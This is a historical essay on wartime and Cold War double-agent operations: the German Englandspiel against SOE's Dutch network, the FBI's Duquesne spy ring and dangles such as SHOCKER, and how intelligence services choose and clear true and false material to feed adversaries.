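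Joseph Schreieder of the German security police then told each prisoner that someone in London had betrayed him. Schreieder and a code expert, Ernst May, could describe the prisoner's instructors and even the colour of a classroom wall. They had learned these details from earlier prisoners, but they led each man to believe he was the first SOE agent they had caught. Many concluded that they had no secrets left to protect, and the details they added helped to persuade the next prisoner.

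Each captured radio operator brought a set and a code, so the network grew as more operators were dropped. TracesOfWar counts 12 channels by late October 1942. Giskes claimed more than 14 over the whole operation. *Mission not accomplished* (Judd, 2002), a review of M. R. D. Foot's history of SOE in the Low Countries, gives 18 transmitters.

London also led the Germans to people they hadn't caught. Peter Niermeyer, an MI6 agent, was still free in October 1942 when SOE sent him money and a better identity card. The agent carrying them, who had Niermeyer's address, landed among Germans. Later that year, Dutch politicians asked a man who called himself Anton de Wilde to prove that he worked for London by getting an agreed announcement onto Radio Oranje, the exiles' station. He was one of Schreieder's informers, and the Germans arranged the announcement through a captured radio. More than 150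 arrests followed.

The Germans also had to produce some sabotage. When SOE ordered an attack on the radio station at Kootwijk, which communicated with U-boats, the Germans fired blanks there for a few minutes and reported that the attackers had run into a minefield. Dutch newspapers reported a failed raid, and SOE told the network that Taconis, who had been a prisoner for five months, had won a decoration. A year later the Germans blew up an old barge full of wrecked aircraft in Rotterdam. They also let a few British airmen escape to Spain. The Germans had therefore arranged the confirmation that London received from outside the radio traffic.

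Accounts differ on how many agents were captured and killed. Time reports that reception parties met 54 agents and that the Germans executed 47. TracesOfWar counts 56 prisoners, including eight MI6 agents, whom the Germans held in the former seminary at Haaren in August 1943. About forty of the agents died at Mauthausen concentration camp in September 1944. The Dutch historian Loe de Jong put the number of deaths connected with the affair at 130, including resistance members.

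TracesOfWar lists 95 drops, which delivered about 15 tonnes of explosives, 2,300 pistols and 75 transmitters, while Time reports almost 200 drops. Even the two German officers' records disagree. The CIA's *North Pole Documents* (1964) compares a summary made for the Abwehr's war diary, which lists fewer than 60,000 cartridges, with Schreieder's memoir, in which he claims 500,000. Schreieder remembered a moon bright enough to drive by on the night Baatsen landed, while Giskes remembered a small crescent behind clouds.

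SOE sent agents to the reception parties for about 14 months, until May 1943, but radio contact lasted a little over two years.

### Every sixteenth letter

Lauwers's security check was a deliberate mistake in the sixteenth letter of a message or in a letter at a multiple of sixteen. To send "arrived safely send money and batteries", he might change the sixteenth letter, the N in "send", and the thirty-second, the I in "batteries", to give "arrived safely semd money and batteroes". The Germans knew that operators used checks and asked for his. He told them it was writing "stip" or "step" for "stop", and under their control he used that mistake instead of the real one.

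According to TracesOfWar, he first sent the three messages he had coded before his arrest, which still contained the genuine check. On 19 March he sent his first message under German direction and left the check out. MI6, which was still handling SOE's radio traffic, noticed and told SOE. Charles Blizard, the head of SOE's Dutch Section, blamed the omission on poor equipment, nerves, forgetfulness or atmospheric interference. He postponed sending the next agent but continued the supply drops, and Baatsen landed nine days later.

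How much the omission should have worried him depends on how often free operators forgot their checks. Suppose London was 90% sure the network was free, and that captured operators left out their checks half the time. The table shows how sure London should have been after three operators had each left out a check, if free operators forgot theirs 5% or 30% of the time.

| Operator and date of omission | Free operators forget 5% of the time | Free operators forget 30% of the time |
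|---|---|---|
| Lauwers, March 1942 | 47% | 84% |
| Han Jordaan, May 1942 | 8% | 76% |
| Gerard van Hemert, summer 1942 | 1% | 66% |

The calculation is crude, because it treats the omissions as independent and the network as either wholly free or wholly captured. SOE's view was closer to the right-hand column, since it thought the checks were too simple to be reliable, and many messages did arrive garbled. But Lauwers had included his check in all 17 messages he sent before his arrest. An operator who forgot it 30% of the time would have had about a 1 in 430 chance of including it in all 17.

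SOE investigated each missing check separately and didn't look for a pattern over time. Bad reception could explain one missing check, but it was a poor explanation for a series of them. After van Hemert's first message arrived without a check, SOE dropped another 35 people into German hands.

London made things worse by replying that Jordaan should teach another operator to use a security check and not forget his own. The Germans were reading the messages, so Jordaan more or less had to give them his real check.

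The Germans tried the same trick on MI6, and it failed. Willem van der Reyden, an MI6 operator they captured in early 1942, left out his security check, and MI6 broke off contact. MI6 also broke off contact that October, when the Germans used Niermeyer's radio. So the checks could work if headquarters acted on them.

Lauwers said he also tried to spell out "caught". He replaced one routine three-letter signal with "cau" and another with "ght", and in August he hid "worked with Jerry" in the meaningless padding at the ends of a message. If London had read either, it should have realised he had been captured. But the people who took down the messages didn't decode them, and the decoders probably ignored the padding. The British burned the telegrams after the war, so this account rests on his word. The Dutch Section's last wartime head did confirm in 1945 that messages had arrived without checks.

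### The later warnings

François van 't Sant, a former head of Dutch intelligence in London, reportedly warned his queen and prime minister from June 1942 onward that everything was going too easily. He had quarrelled with SOE and offered no details, so his warning justified a review more than a large change of belief.

In the autumn London began asking agents to come home and report, and none came. The Germans replied that George Jambroes, who was supposed to lead a secret army of about a thousand saboteurs, was indispensable. When London insisted, they said he had died in a gunfight. They also said that his successor had died in France and that two other men London had asked for had been arrested in Paris. Each story was plausible on its own. If each man had had an even chance of getting back from a free network, the chance that all four would fail was 1 in 16, whereas a captured network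 was certain not to send its leaders back.

Leo Marks, SOE's 22-year-old head of codes, noticed that SOE had never received "an indecipherable message from Holland due to mistakes in coding" (quoted in Malcher, 2021, *Dutch Resistance 1941-43*). Operators elsewhere often sent messages that nobody could decode, and *The lighter side of sabotage* (Rouse, 1998), a review of Marks's memoir, attributes these errors to fear, fatigue and haste. If one field message in ten normally arrived unreadable, fifty readable ones in a row would happen by chance about once in 200 times. The Germans didn't know that the absence of errors was a sign of control, so they couldn't correct it.

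The Dutch operators might have just been careful, so Marks tested one. He sent a message so badly garbled that he thought only a trained cryptographer could read it. A free agent should have asked London to repeat it, but the reply showed that somebody had understood. Marks also described a British operator who signed off with "HH", for "Heil Hitler", as German operators did, and immediately got "HH" back. These tests should have made London nearly certain of German control. Marks reported his suspicions in January 1943, and his superior told him not to discuss them. The evidence for the tests is Marks's own account, told long afterwards.

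The Royal Air Force lost 12 aircraft and 83 men on supply flights to the Netherlands, a loss rate of over 10%, compared with a normal 1–3%. Good German air defences could explain some of this, so the losses were weaker evidence than Marks's tests, but they didn't depend on the network's own messages.

In June 1943 Colonel de Bruijne, SOE's Dutch partner in London, learned from a message smuggled out of Haaren that the Germans had arrested eight parachutists, including Dourlein. He should have given it heavy weight because it came from outside the network. He accepted that some agents were in prison but thought the organisation had survived, partly because it had a new leader, whose work London knew of only through the captured radios.

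In September, Seymour Bingham, who had succeeded Blizard as head of the Dutch Section a year earlier, finally sent someone without telling the network. The man landed in northern France and spent a few weeks in the Netherlands but couldn't find out what was going on.

Dourlein and another prisoner, Ben Ubbink, had escaped from Haaren on the night of 29–30 August. They squeezed through the windows above their cell doors, hid in the guards' bathroom and climbed down a rope made of bed straps during a thunderstorm. They reached Bern on 20 November, and the Dutch military attaché there telegraphed their report that the whole organisation was in German hands. De Bruijne believed them, but his British colleague did not.

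Giskes had already radioed London that the Gestapo had turned the two men and was sending them to Britain. That message should have had little effect on London's belief, because a captured network would certainly send it to discredit escaped prisoners, and a free one would send it if it were true. SOE nevertheless arrested both men when they arrived in February 1944, and they were in Brixton prison from late May until mid-June.

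SOE did have reasons to be suspicious. Ubbink had contradicted himself, and both men had relied on a helper whom London wrongly believed to be a German agent. A Dutch resistance group killed the helper in January. An honest escaper may tell much the same story as a released double agent. Ab Homburg, an SOE agent, had cut his way out of a cell with a sharpened spoon in 1941, and other agents refused to believe him too.

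By late November three more prisoners had escaped, and according to the CIA's study Giskes reported that the outlook for his 11 radio circuits was practically hopeless. London's messages contained less and less of substance. In April Giskes sent a mocking farewell to "Messrs Blunt, Bingham and Successors Ltd." (Blunt was Blizard's alias), complaining that they were doing business without their sole agent.

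### Mistake or sacrifice

MI5 interrogated Giskes at Camp 020 in the summer of 1945, and SOE conducted its own investigation of the affair. The Dutch parliament set up a commission in 1947 to examine its government's wartime conduct, including the Englandspiel. According to TracesOfWar, none of the inquiries found evidence that the British had deliberately sacrificed the agents. Leendert Donker, the commission's chairman, called the idea a horrendous accusation.

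The Spectator's *Counter-Espionage* (1953) described the affair as still a mystery after the Dutch inquiry, with some suspicion of treachery at SOE headquarters. Its reviewer pointed out that six German operators had worked more than 14 links, and that a trained listener can recognise another operator's touch as easily as a familiar voice. But SOE recorded its operators' touch only from 1943, and a skilled operator could copy it, as MI5 had done with TATE's. When Giskes's memoir led to a demand in Parliament for an investigation, the British government replied that publishing details would be against the public interest.

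The interrogations also encouraged the treason theory. Schreieder had told many prisoners that London had betrayed them, so survivors and their contacts had heard from the Germans that there was a traitor.

Another theory is that London discovered the German game and played along. Englandspiel.eu's *The Game* dates the decision to play along to late March 1942, when London announced an agent, postponed his dispatch and then sent one anyway. Lauwers believed at the time that London had understood his warning and was fooling the Germans. The writer Pieter Hans Hoets connected the affair with the deception about Calais, but the Allies hadn't chosen an invasion site in 1942. There is also no sign that the Germans increased their garrison in the Netherlands because of the affair.

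Jo Wolters, who also supports the theory, argues that nobody in London could have known the Germans would kill the agents. But the laws of war allowed the execution of spies, and Britain had been executing German ones.

The theory also doesn't easily explain what London was feeding the Germans. Jambroes landed with the real plan for the secret army, uncoded, and other agents brought genuine codes, addresses and weapons. Nobody has identified the lie that this true material was meant to support. London's behaviour also counts against the theory. Until May 1943 it acted as if it believed its agents. After the escapes, once it knew that the Germans controlled the network, its messages became meaningless and the Germans noticed.

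Incompetence explains the record better than deliberate sacrifice does, and SOE had reasons not to look too closely. Rotman, in *Chef de Codage*, describes an intelligence establishment that worked against SOE whenever it could. Van der Mandele, a retired economist, notes that SOE had few other successes to show until March 1943. He compares its attitude to the tunnel vision of a detective with a favourite suspect, and adds that other SOE sections also ignored signs that the enemy had captured their radios. Judd thinks the same wish to avoid the worst explanation helped keep the Germans from discovering Double Cross. The burned telegrams leave some room for doubt, but there is little support for the idea that SOE's agents were deliberately sacrificed.

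### Other captured networks

In France, the German security service began using captured SOE radios for the same kind of deception in 1943. After it captured Gilbert Norman, an operator in the large PROSPER network, a message in his name reached London in June 1943 without his true security check. London scolded him for forgetting it, just as it had scolded Jordaan, and the Germans made him reveal it. SOE kept sending agents to captured networks until 1944.

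A better test exposed one of the French games in May 1944. An SOE officer flew over France and asked to speak by radiotelephone to Frank Pickersgill, an agent he suspected the Germans had captured. The Germans could copy a code or a style of Morse, but for this they needed Pickersgill himself to speak. He and another prisoner refused to help, so a German with imperfect English had to answer.

Soviet services had done something similar without capturing radios. From 1921 the secret police ran the Trust, a supposed monarchist underground that attracted Russian émigrés and several foreign intelligence services. In 1925 Sidney Reilly, a former British agent, crossed the border to meet its leaders, and the Soviets shot him. The émigré politician Vasily Shulgin toured Russia that winter to see for himself, with guides supplied by the Trust, and came home convinced that the underground was real.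 The deception collapsed in 1927 when one of its operatives fled to Finland and exposed it.

After 1945, communist services used real resistance movements as cover. The Polish security police broke the anti-communist organisation WiN (Freedom and Independence) and created a false leadership that received money, radios and agents from the CIA and MI6. Polish radio revealed the deception in December 1952. From 1949, MI6 also sent émigrés by boat to join partisans in the Baltic states, but Soviet security officers controlled many of the groups that met them.

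In each case the sponsor had to rely on the network itself to check whether it was sound. It could send a new agent to inspect the old ones, but the old agents arranged where he landed, whom he met and how he reported back. MI5 could read decrypted messages to see what the Abwehr thought of its agents, whereas SOE learned the truth about its Dutch network from two men who had escaped from prison.

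## FBI double agents, from the Duquesne ring to Cold War dangles

The FBI controlled a radio on Long Island and was receiving instructions and money from German intelligence in Hamburg nearly two years before the Germans in The Hague began answering SOE's messages. The case ended with 33 convictions. The FBI has published the sentence each person received, but much less about what its false reports achieved, then or later.

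### How William Sebold reached the FBI

Sebold was a German-born American who had fought in the German army in the First World War and later worked in aircraft factories in the United States. In February 1939 he went back to Germany to visit his mother. A Gestapo man met him at Hamburg and told him to expect a visit, according to the FBI's *Duquesne Spy Ring*. In September a Dr Gassner questioned him about American military aircraft and asked him to return to the United States as a spy. Major Ritter, who was running SNOW at the time, also called on him, using the name "Dr Renken". Sebold agreed because he feared for his family.

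Somebody had stolen his passport, which gave him a good reason to visit the American consulate in Cologne. There he secretly told the staff what had happened and offered to work with the FBI. The historian Batvinis (2020) writes in *The First Victory* that he confided instead in the consul in Genoa, just before he sailed. He may have told both consulates. Either way, the FBI was expecting him when he reached New York on 8 February 1940.

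He had five tiny photographs of instructions under the back of his watch. He was to deliver three of them to German agents in New York: Lilly Stein, Everett Roeder and Frederick Duquesne. He was also to contact Herman Lang, who worked for the company that made the secret Norden bombsight. One FBI agent later recalled thinking that the story "did not make good sense". It meant the Germans had sent a man who didn't want to spy and had given him the names of their other spies.

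The names were also the best way to check his story. Within weeks Sebold had won the confidence of all four people and established that they were German agents. Hamburg might have given away one unimportant spy to make Sebold look honest, but it was unlikely to sacrifice both Roeder, who designed confidential equipment for the army and navy, and Lang, who had reconstructed secret plans from memory for the Germans in 1938.

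### The radio and the office

FBI agents built a radio station in a two-room bungalow at Centerport, on Long Island, and got their first reply from Hamburg on 18 May 1940. The agents transmitted the messages themselves, pretending to be Sebold. The FBI counts more than 300 messages sent and 200 received over 16 months, while Batvinis counts more than 700 in 14 months. The main arrests came a little over 13 months after first contact, so the FBI's 16 months probably start from Sebold's arrival.

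The Germans also had trouble paying their American agents. When they asked Sebold for ideas, he suggested a sham business, the Diesel Research Company, with a bank account they could wire money to. They accepted in November 1940, which put the FBI in charge of the spies' pay as well as their radio link. FBI agents had chosen an office for Sebold where they could observe his meetings. According to the FBI's *The Duquesne Spy Ring*, they fitted it with hidden microphones and a two-way mirror, and filmed his visitors from behind the mirror.

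When Sebold first visited Duquesne's office, Duquesne was worried about hidden microphones, so he handed Sebold a note suggesting that they talk elsewhere, and they went to a self-service restaurant. But he trusted Sebold, and later he sat in Sebold's office and explained on film how to start fires in factories. He also handed over photographs of a new bomb, which he said he had stolen from a DuPont plant. He got much of his other information by writing to companies and posing as a student.

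The FBI calls Duquesne the leader of the ring, but Batvinis describes four separate rings that came together only because they all dealt with Sebold. Sebold didn't recruit the main agents. Roeder had agreed to spy in 1936, and Stein had attended the same Hamburg spy school as Sebold. Many of the rest were cooks, stewards and other seamen who carried messages across the Atlantic.

### Why the FBI made arrests

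MI5 decided what TATE and GARBO reported, but Duquesne and his associates were real spies, and the FBI controlled only one of their links to Germany. Seamen took documents to neutral ports, and others sent letters to addresses in Europe. Two members had their own radio in a Bronx apartment, though the FBI intercepted its messages. A clearance committee could delay the convoy details sent through Centerport until the ships had changed course, but it had no control over letters that stewards carried, so the longer the FBI waited, the more real secrets could reach Germany.

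The operation also carried a risk of violence. Paul Bante delivered dynamite and detonators to Sebold. Erich Strunck, a seaman, wanted to steal a British officer's diplomatic bag and push the officer overboard. Sebold persuaded him that it was too risky, an argument that a loyal German agent could also have made.

The FBI had to arrest Paul Fehse, who organised many of the seamen, earlier than the others. He had grown nervous and taken a job on a ship due to leave for Lisbon on 29 March 1941, planning to desert there and return to Germany. Agents arrested him before he could leave. On 1 April he was sentenced to a year and a day in prison for failing to register as a foreign agent. Because he pleaded guilty to this minor charge, the FBI didn't have to reveal its evidence in court, and it kept running Sebold for another three months. Fehse later pleaded guilty to espionage and was sentenced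 to 15 years.

The main arrests began on 29 June 1941. The next day The Pittsburgh Press (1941) reported that 29 people had been charged, five of whom were already in custody. The number charged later rose to 33. Nineteen pleaded guilty. The other 14 went on trial in Brooklyn on 3 September, and a jury convicted them all around midnight on 12–13 December, less than a week after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

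Duquesne and Lang each received 18 years, Roeder 16 and Stein 10. Bante, who had supplied the dynamite, received only 18 months because he pleaded guilty to the registration offence. The FBI says the sentences came to more than 300 years, but its list of individual sentences adds up to about 265. The total passes 300 only if it includes 40 years of concurrent terms.

According to Batvinis, the FBI wanted to build a case for trial, learn how German intelligence worked, and neutralise its spies by controlling them. Going to trial meant giving up that control, because the films showed the Abwehr how long it had been talking to the FBI. Giving it up was reasonable in June 1941, because the United States was still neutral and had no invasion to hide, so a trusted channel to Hamburg was less useful to it than to Britain. The public arrests also hurt Germany politically. Hans Thomsen, the German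 chargé d'affaires in Washington, who had known nothing of the operation, complained to Berlin that the spies had probably not helped the war effort and might alienate Germany's last American sympathisers.

The Germans' questions about monthly aircraft production and shipments to Britain had also been useful, because they showed what the Germans didn't know. Sebold and Roeder also met a Japanese naval officer, which confirmed that Germany and Japan were sharing intelligence.

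Batvinis says the verdicts broke German espionage in the United States for the rest of the war. The FBI says, more cautiously, that it was confident no major network remained. That confidence rested partly on what Sebold knew, and he knew only the agents the Germans had let him meet.

### The wartime radio double

After the United States entered the war, the FBI had more reason to keep a German channel open. In February 1942, a month after the judge sentenced the Duquesne ring, another agent began transmitting from a secluded house on Long Island. The FBI's *ND-98* (2004) identifies him only by that code name and as an import-export business owner who had offered his services for money. The house was probably the one at Wading River that FBI Studies (2023) describes as the bureau's second wartime station on the island.

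The Germans replied at once and asked about troop movements and arms and aircraft production. They had just learned from a public trial that the FBI had run one Long Island radio for more than a year, so a new one should have made them suspicious. They may have badly needed a source, or they may have wanted to see what the FBI would send.

ND-98 had no known ring of real spies around him, so leaving him in place did much less harm than leaving Duquesne free. Most of his reports contained accurate information of little value. The FBI occasionally added false reports after clearing them with the army and navy.

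The FBI says German commanders massed their defences where ND-98's reports had said an attack would come, and that he helped the Allies win battles up to and including the Normandy landings. But it doesn't name a German unit that moved because of him or quote a German assessment that used his reports. Historians have had trouble proving such an effect even for GARBO, whose case they can check against the German war diaries.

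### Three Cold War dangles

After the war the FBI and the armed services often created double agents from scratch by choosing a loyal American with access to secrets and putting him where a communist service would find him. Masterman had almost always failed at this, but three of the American operations are now fairly well known.

| | SHOCKER | LEMONADE | SHOWDOWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double agent | Joseph Cassidy, army sergeant | Arthur Lindberg, navy officer | Bill Tanner, navy engineer |
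| Target | GRU, Soviet military intelligence | Soviet officials at the United Nations | MfS, East German intelligence |
| Purpose | Identify officers and learn methods, later mislead weapons research | Expose spying on the navy | Learn what the adversary wanted to know about submarines |
| Duration | 1959 to about 1982 | August 1977 to May 1978 | December 1981 to November 1983 |
| Material passed | 45,000 pages, many of them secret | Declassified papers, then classified ones as bait | Controlled information on submarine communications and an anti-submarine system |
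| Result | Ten Soviet agents identified, none arrested | Two convicted, one expelled | One convicted |
| Known cost | Two FBI agents killed, real secrets lost, a nerve-gas formula given away | Months of work, little of value passed | Some submarine information, danger to Tanner |

The public knows about LEMONADE and SHOWDOWN largely because they ended in arrests. SHOCKER led to none, and the journalist David Wise spent years uncovering it. He told C-SPAN he had done 450 interviews. The army first said it had no record of the case, then found the file and refused to release it. Wise's account therefore depends heavily on participants' memories, and even Cassidy knew only part of the story.

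**SHOCKER** began in 1959, when the FBI asked Cassidy to play volleyball at a YMCA near the White House. The FBI knew that Boris Polikarpov, a GRU officer, played there on Thursday nights. It told Cassidy to put his uniform back on after playing and sit outside on the steps. After six months, Polikarpov invited him to dinner. Begoum called this method a stake-out, and Wise thinks it worked because the Russians believed they had found Cassidy themselves. Abwehr officers had also valued agents they discovered themselves.

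The GRU taught Cassidy to make hollow rocks from papier-mâché and leave film inside them. It sent messages back on microdots, photographs the size of a full stop. Over 21 years he dealt with nine handlers, who all called themselves Mike. He passed 45,000 pages, about 40 a week, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had to approve every document.

The most valuable discovery came after the army moved Cassidy to Florida. Soviet diplomats couldn't travel that far from Washington, so the GRU had to use an "illegal", a spy with no embassy connection. In 1971 FBI agents watched through a night scope as a man felt around for Cassidy's rock beneath a palm tree. He drove off, then came back because he had forgotten to leave the signal that he had collected it. Agents read the number plate and found that the man, a Mexican graduate student in Utah, had hired the car in his own name.

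The FBI enrolled one of its own men at the same university, and he became close enough to the student to look after his child. The student eventually tried to recruit him for the Soviets. In August 1977, when the suspect was teaching in Minnesota, two FBI agents following him by air died in a crash during a storm. A year later he confessed to working for the Soviet Union, according to Wise, but the Justice Department refused to allow his arrest. By questioning him, the FBI had also given the GRU a strong reason to suspect Cassidy.

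**LEMONADE** was much shorter. Lindberg took a cruise on a Soviet ship in August 1977 and, when it returned to New York, handed an officer a note offering to sell information. A Soviet agent telephoned him, and over the following months the Soviets left him instructions and money in orange juice cartons, cigarette packets and a piece of rubber hose. Most of the hiding places were along the New Jersey Turnpike.

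He gave them declassified papers in return, according to the FBI's *Orange Juice Cartons and Rubber Hoses* (2006). For the final exchange on 20 May 1978, the FBI gave him five canisters of classified material so it could catch the Soviets with real secrets. Two agents hid in the boot of his car, and others waited nearby. The agents arrested two KGB officers, Valdik Enger and Rudolf Chernyayev, who became the first Soviet officials to stand trial for espionage in the United States. The government expelled a third man, who had diplomatic immunity.

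A Naval Investigative Service account published by NCISA History (2019) confirms that SHOWDOWN was the Charleston operation that led to Alfred Zehe's arrest. In 1980 Ron Olive, a navy investigator, was looking for fraud at an electronics centre in Charleston, South Carolina. He noticed that much of its work concerned submarine communications and thought the Soviets would want to know about it. He later changed the operation's target to East Germany.

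Investigators interviewed several employees under the pretext of a security survey and chose Tanner, a calm man with a good record. On 21 December 1981 he walked into the East German embassy in Washington and offered secrets for money. He met East German agents about a dozen times, seven of them in Mexico City, and received more than $21,000. One meeting was in East Berlin, where the FBI couldn't have protected him. His case officer told him he could still refuse, but he agreed to go.

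Tanner's main contact was Zehe, a physicist from Dresden. In the autumn of 1983 the FBI learned that Zehe was coming to a conference in Boston. Tanner approached him in a hotel lobby on 3 November, and agents arrested Zehe when he tried to leave. Zehe pleaded guilty and in April 1985 received four concurrent eight-year terms. The prosecution was unprecedented because all the spying charged had taken place outside the United States.

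Tanner, Lindberg and Cassidy were very different from the vain con men in the CIA's guide, probably because of how they were chosen. The CIA took people who came from the other side, whereas the navy could reject anyone who seemed unreliable. An officer who handled a similar case described the usual candidates as loyal, patriotic and dependable. Such a person was easier to control but had to learn how to lie to a trained intelligence officer.

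### Did the nerve-gas deception backfire?

From 1962 to 1969 Cassidy worked at Edgewood Arsenal in Maryland, where the army developed nerve gas. Chemists there had made a deadly compound that was too unstable to use in weapons. With the Joint Chiefs' approval, the FBI had Cassidy give the Soviets the formula, under the name GJ, so that they would waste years trying to make it work.

Penguin Random House's summary of Wise's *Cassidy's Run* (2000) suggests that the deception could have spurred Moscow to create the world's most powerful nerve gas. Vil Mirzayanov, a Soviet chemist whom Wise interviewed, revealed the existence of the gas, Novichok, and said it was ten times as powerful as anything in the American arsenal.

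For the claim to be true, Soviet chemists must have believed the formula, changed their research because of it, and found something useful that they would otherwise have missed or found later. Their laboratory records might show whether this happened. The GRU seems to have trusted Cassidy, given his long career, but that is little evidence of what the chemists believed or did. The Soviet Union already had a large nerve-gas programme, which might have produced Novichok without any help.

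The plan was still risky because GJ was a real poison, whereas a false report about an invasion becomes useless once the invasion is over. If Soviet chemists had solved the stability problem, they would have gained a weapon the Americans had failed to make. Even if they failed, the formula gave them a reason to think the Americans were ahead and to ask for more money. In *Polyakov's Run*, Garthoff (2000) asked whether American intelligence had been too clever in deceiving the Soviets. His example was Dmitri Polyakov, a GRU general who worked for the Americans and passed Moscow false information in a similar deception involving biological weapons.

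### What the dangles were worth

Accounts of SHOCKER differ on who the ten Soviet agents were. C-SPAN's interview gives nine handlers and ten agents altogether, but Penguin Random House includes the professor, his wife and a sleeper agent in New York among the ten. The handlers were probably the least valuable discoveries, because the FBI already knew about Polikarpov and the GRU could replace any officer it lost. The professor and the sleeper had no embassy connection, so the FBI might never have found them without Cassidy.

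The sleeper's instructions also show how much the GRU trusted Cassidy. If Cassidy reported that the United States was planning a nuclear attack, the sleeper was to climb a rock in Central Park and warn Moscow by radio. A source under FBI control had become part of the Soviet warning system, which gave the FBI a remarkable channel to Moscow but meant that a mistake could have been catastrophic.

Prison sentences were a smaller gain than they appeared, because governments exchanged the prisoners. Enger and Chernyayev went home in return for five Soviet dissidents. Zehe left less than ten weeks after his sentencing, when the United States exchanged him and three others for 23 prisoners in East German and Polish jails. Those 23 benefited greatly from the arrests that made the swap possible.

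The questions an adversary asked a double agent were useful even when nobody went to prison. In a later operation in Newfoundland, a navy officer named Donna Geiger pretended to be disgruntled and offered secrets to the crew of a Soviet ship. Her contact asked about the seabed listening system that tracked submarines, and then about what the Americans knew of the sounds Soviet submarines made. The navy learned from the second question which of its advantages worried the Soviets. Canadian police arrested the contact, Stephen Ratkai, in June 1988.

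The questions an adversary doesn't ask are harder to interpret. While hunting for a suspected mole, the FBI ran a double agent against the KGB for six months, hoping that the subjects the KGB didn't ask about would show what its mole already covered. The Week's *The inside man* quotes a former agent who says the KGB "never asked the right questions". That could have meant that the mole was supplying the answers, that there was no mole, or that the KGB thought this agent couldn't get them.

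Navy investigators also hoped that dangles would make hostile services afraid to accept real volunteers. They had in mind John Walker, a walk-in who had done enormous damage to the navy. But a service should turn every volunteer away only if dangles greatly outnumber real ones. Suppose a real volunteer helps Moscow ten times as much as a dangle harms it. Moscow should then accept anyone with more than a 1 in 11 chance of being real, so the Americans would have to send more than ten dangles for every traitor. For someone as useful as Walker, Moscow should accept an even lower chance. Dangles could still make the KGB spend more time testing its volunteers, but the navy's account doesn't show how often that happened.

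A mole could tell Moscow which of its sources were dangles. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to the KGB in 1985, and Orleans describes how the KGB used a dangle of its own to help protect him. SHOCKER, LEMONADE and SHOWDOWN had all ended by then, so Ames can't have exposed them while they were running. If a mole did expose a later dangle, Moscow could keep questioning the double agent and choose its questions to mislead the FBI.

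## What was given away: how feed material is made, cleared and paid for

The Joint Chiefs of Staff had to approve every document that Joseph Cassidy passed to the GRU in Operation SHOCKER. Every double-agent case requires similar decisions about what to release, because an adversary soon loses interest in an agent who supplies nothing. The controller has to release enough true information to keep the agent credible without doing more harm than the agent is worth. X-2, the American wartime counterespionage branch, called this material "foodstuff".

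### What makes a report affordable

A true report gives away the least when the adversary already has the information. In 1987 the KGB sent one of its own officers, Aleksandr Zhomov, to offer his services to the CIA in Moscow. That June, according to Orleans, he gave the CIA a complete and accurate list of the agents the KGB had arrested in 1985 and 1986. The CIA already knew about these losses, so the list revealed little, but it suggested that Zhomov had access to real files. It also made it easier to believe his false claim that brilliant KGB surveillance had led to the arrests, when Aldrich Ames had betrayed the agents.

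A true report can also be harmless because it arrives too late, as GARBO's warning did on the night of the Normandy landings. The controller then has to blame the delay on someone or something other than the agent, and he can't use slow post as the excuse every time.

Other true reports are too trivial to matter. Zhomov's first delivery included recent surveillance photographs of Jack Downing, the CIA's station chief in Moscow, and his wife. The photographs supported Zhomov's claim that he supervised the teams following Downing. Downing presumably already knew that the KGB was watching him.

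Sometimes the controller has to give up something of real value. Zhomov also warned the CIA that the KGB was about to send it a series of false volunteers, and from July the KGB sent them. The warning was true, so those volunteers could no longer deceive the CIA. But the KGB made up for much of this loss. The CIA accepted the volunteers anyway, because it feared that turning them away would make the KGB suspect Zhomov of warning it, and handling them took up most of the Moscow station's time.

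A false report is safe to pass if the adversary can't check it, or sees no need to. During the Battle of the Bulge in December 1944, two of X-2's double agents told the Germans that Patton's Third Army was moving to the Ardennes in sections, when it was actually moving all at once. Cowden recounts in *OSS Double-Agent Operations in World War II* that the Germans already assumed a whole army couldn't travel so far so fast in such bad weather. They gave one of the two agents the Iron Cross the following February.

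### DRAGOMAN's long messages

Juan Frutos, code-named DRAGOMAN, was X-2's best-documented case, and for months his controllers had too little material to give the Germans. Frutos was a Spaniard living in the French port of Cherbourg who had worked for the Abwehr since 1935. In May 1944 the Germans gave him two radios and told him to report on ships, troops, tanks and artillery if the Allies landed. He sent ten messages in the two weeks after D-Day, then decided it was too dangerous and hid the radios in his attic.

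X-2 arrested him on 8 July, and he quickly agreed to change sides. London wanted to question him in England, but he had not transmitted since 20 June and a longer gap would have looked suspicious. He resumed transmitting on 25 July.

Frutos's messages had always been terse, so his case officers added detail slowly. From August they also needed the approval of the 212 Committee, on which X-2 and two Allied army groups decided what American double agents in France and Germany could tell the enemy. The committee was slow. It ruled out using Frutos for deception and refused to release anything that might endanger Allied operations, so he couldn't even give details of the troops passing through Cherbourg harbour in plain sight.

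He had to explain why he knew so little, and he blamed local security, his subsources and limits on his movements. His case officers complained that the rules forced him into "equivocation, circumlocution, inference, explanation, avoidance". By October his messages were almost too long to handle.

This could easily have exposed him. The Germans had chosen Frutos because he lived beside a harbour, and an honest agent there would sometimes have counted the ships. One excuse is believable, but a free agent is unlikely to need a new one every week. His messages were also long, whereas a real spy would have wanted to keep them short so that the Allies had less time to locate his transmitter.

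The Germans don't seem to have noticed. They praised Frutos and sent him more detailed questions. Cowden reports that German intelligence officers, interrogated after the war, said they had never suspected their agents in France, though they thought the information was poor. Friedrich Kaulen, who had recruited several of these agents, trusted one enough to meet him beside the Gironde in April 1945. French and American soldiers killed Kaulen while trying to capture him.

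The committee's caution therefore reduced X-2's influence more than its security. According to X-2's own history, a shortage of good foodstuff prevented X-2 from convincing the Abwehr that some of its agents were useful. By the spring of 1945, X-2 had 15 double agents in France and Germany besides Frutos, and the Germans thought they had as many spies behind Allied lines as they needed. Mediocre agents were good enough to maintain that belief, but they were less useful for deception.

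The committee relented in December. The Abwehr had asked Frutos about the nets that merchant ships used to stop torpedoes, and the British were already passing it false figures through their own agents. Frutos gave it more false figures on 27 and 28 December and attributed them to an imaginary second mate on an American cargo ship. A U-boat crew might discover that a particular ship had nets, but it couldn't easily find out how many ships had them. X-2 said senior officers had edited the second mate's reports to fit what the Germans already knew and what other trusted agents had told them.

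### The KGB's reluctance to pay

KGB officers had a stronger reason than the 212 Committee to release too little. Orleans writes that the officers feared punishment if a superior later decided the material had been too sensitive. Ames said after his arrest that nobody in the Soviet military would approve releasing even a worthless document, for fear that a tribunal would have them shot for treason.

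As a result, dangles who worked inside the KGB usually claimed to have only "peripheral or infrequent access" to the information the CIA wanted most. CIA officers came to recognise this claim as a sign of a dangle. It was weak evidence by itself, since a genuine clerk might truthfully say the same, but it was stronger when a man's job should have given him much more access.

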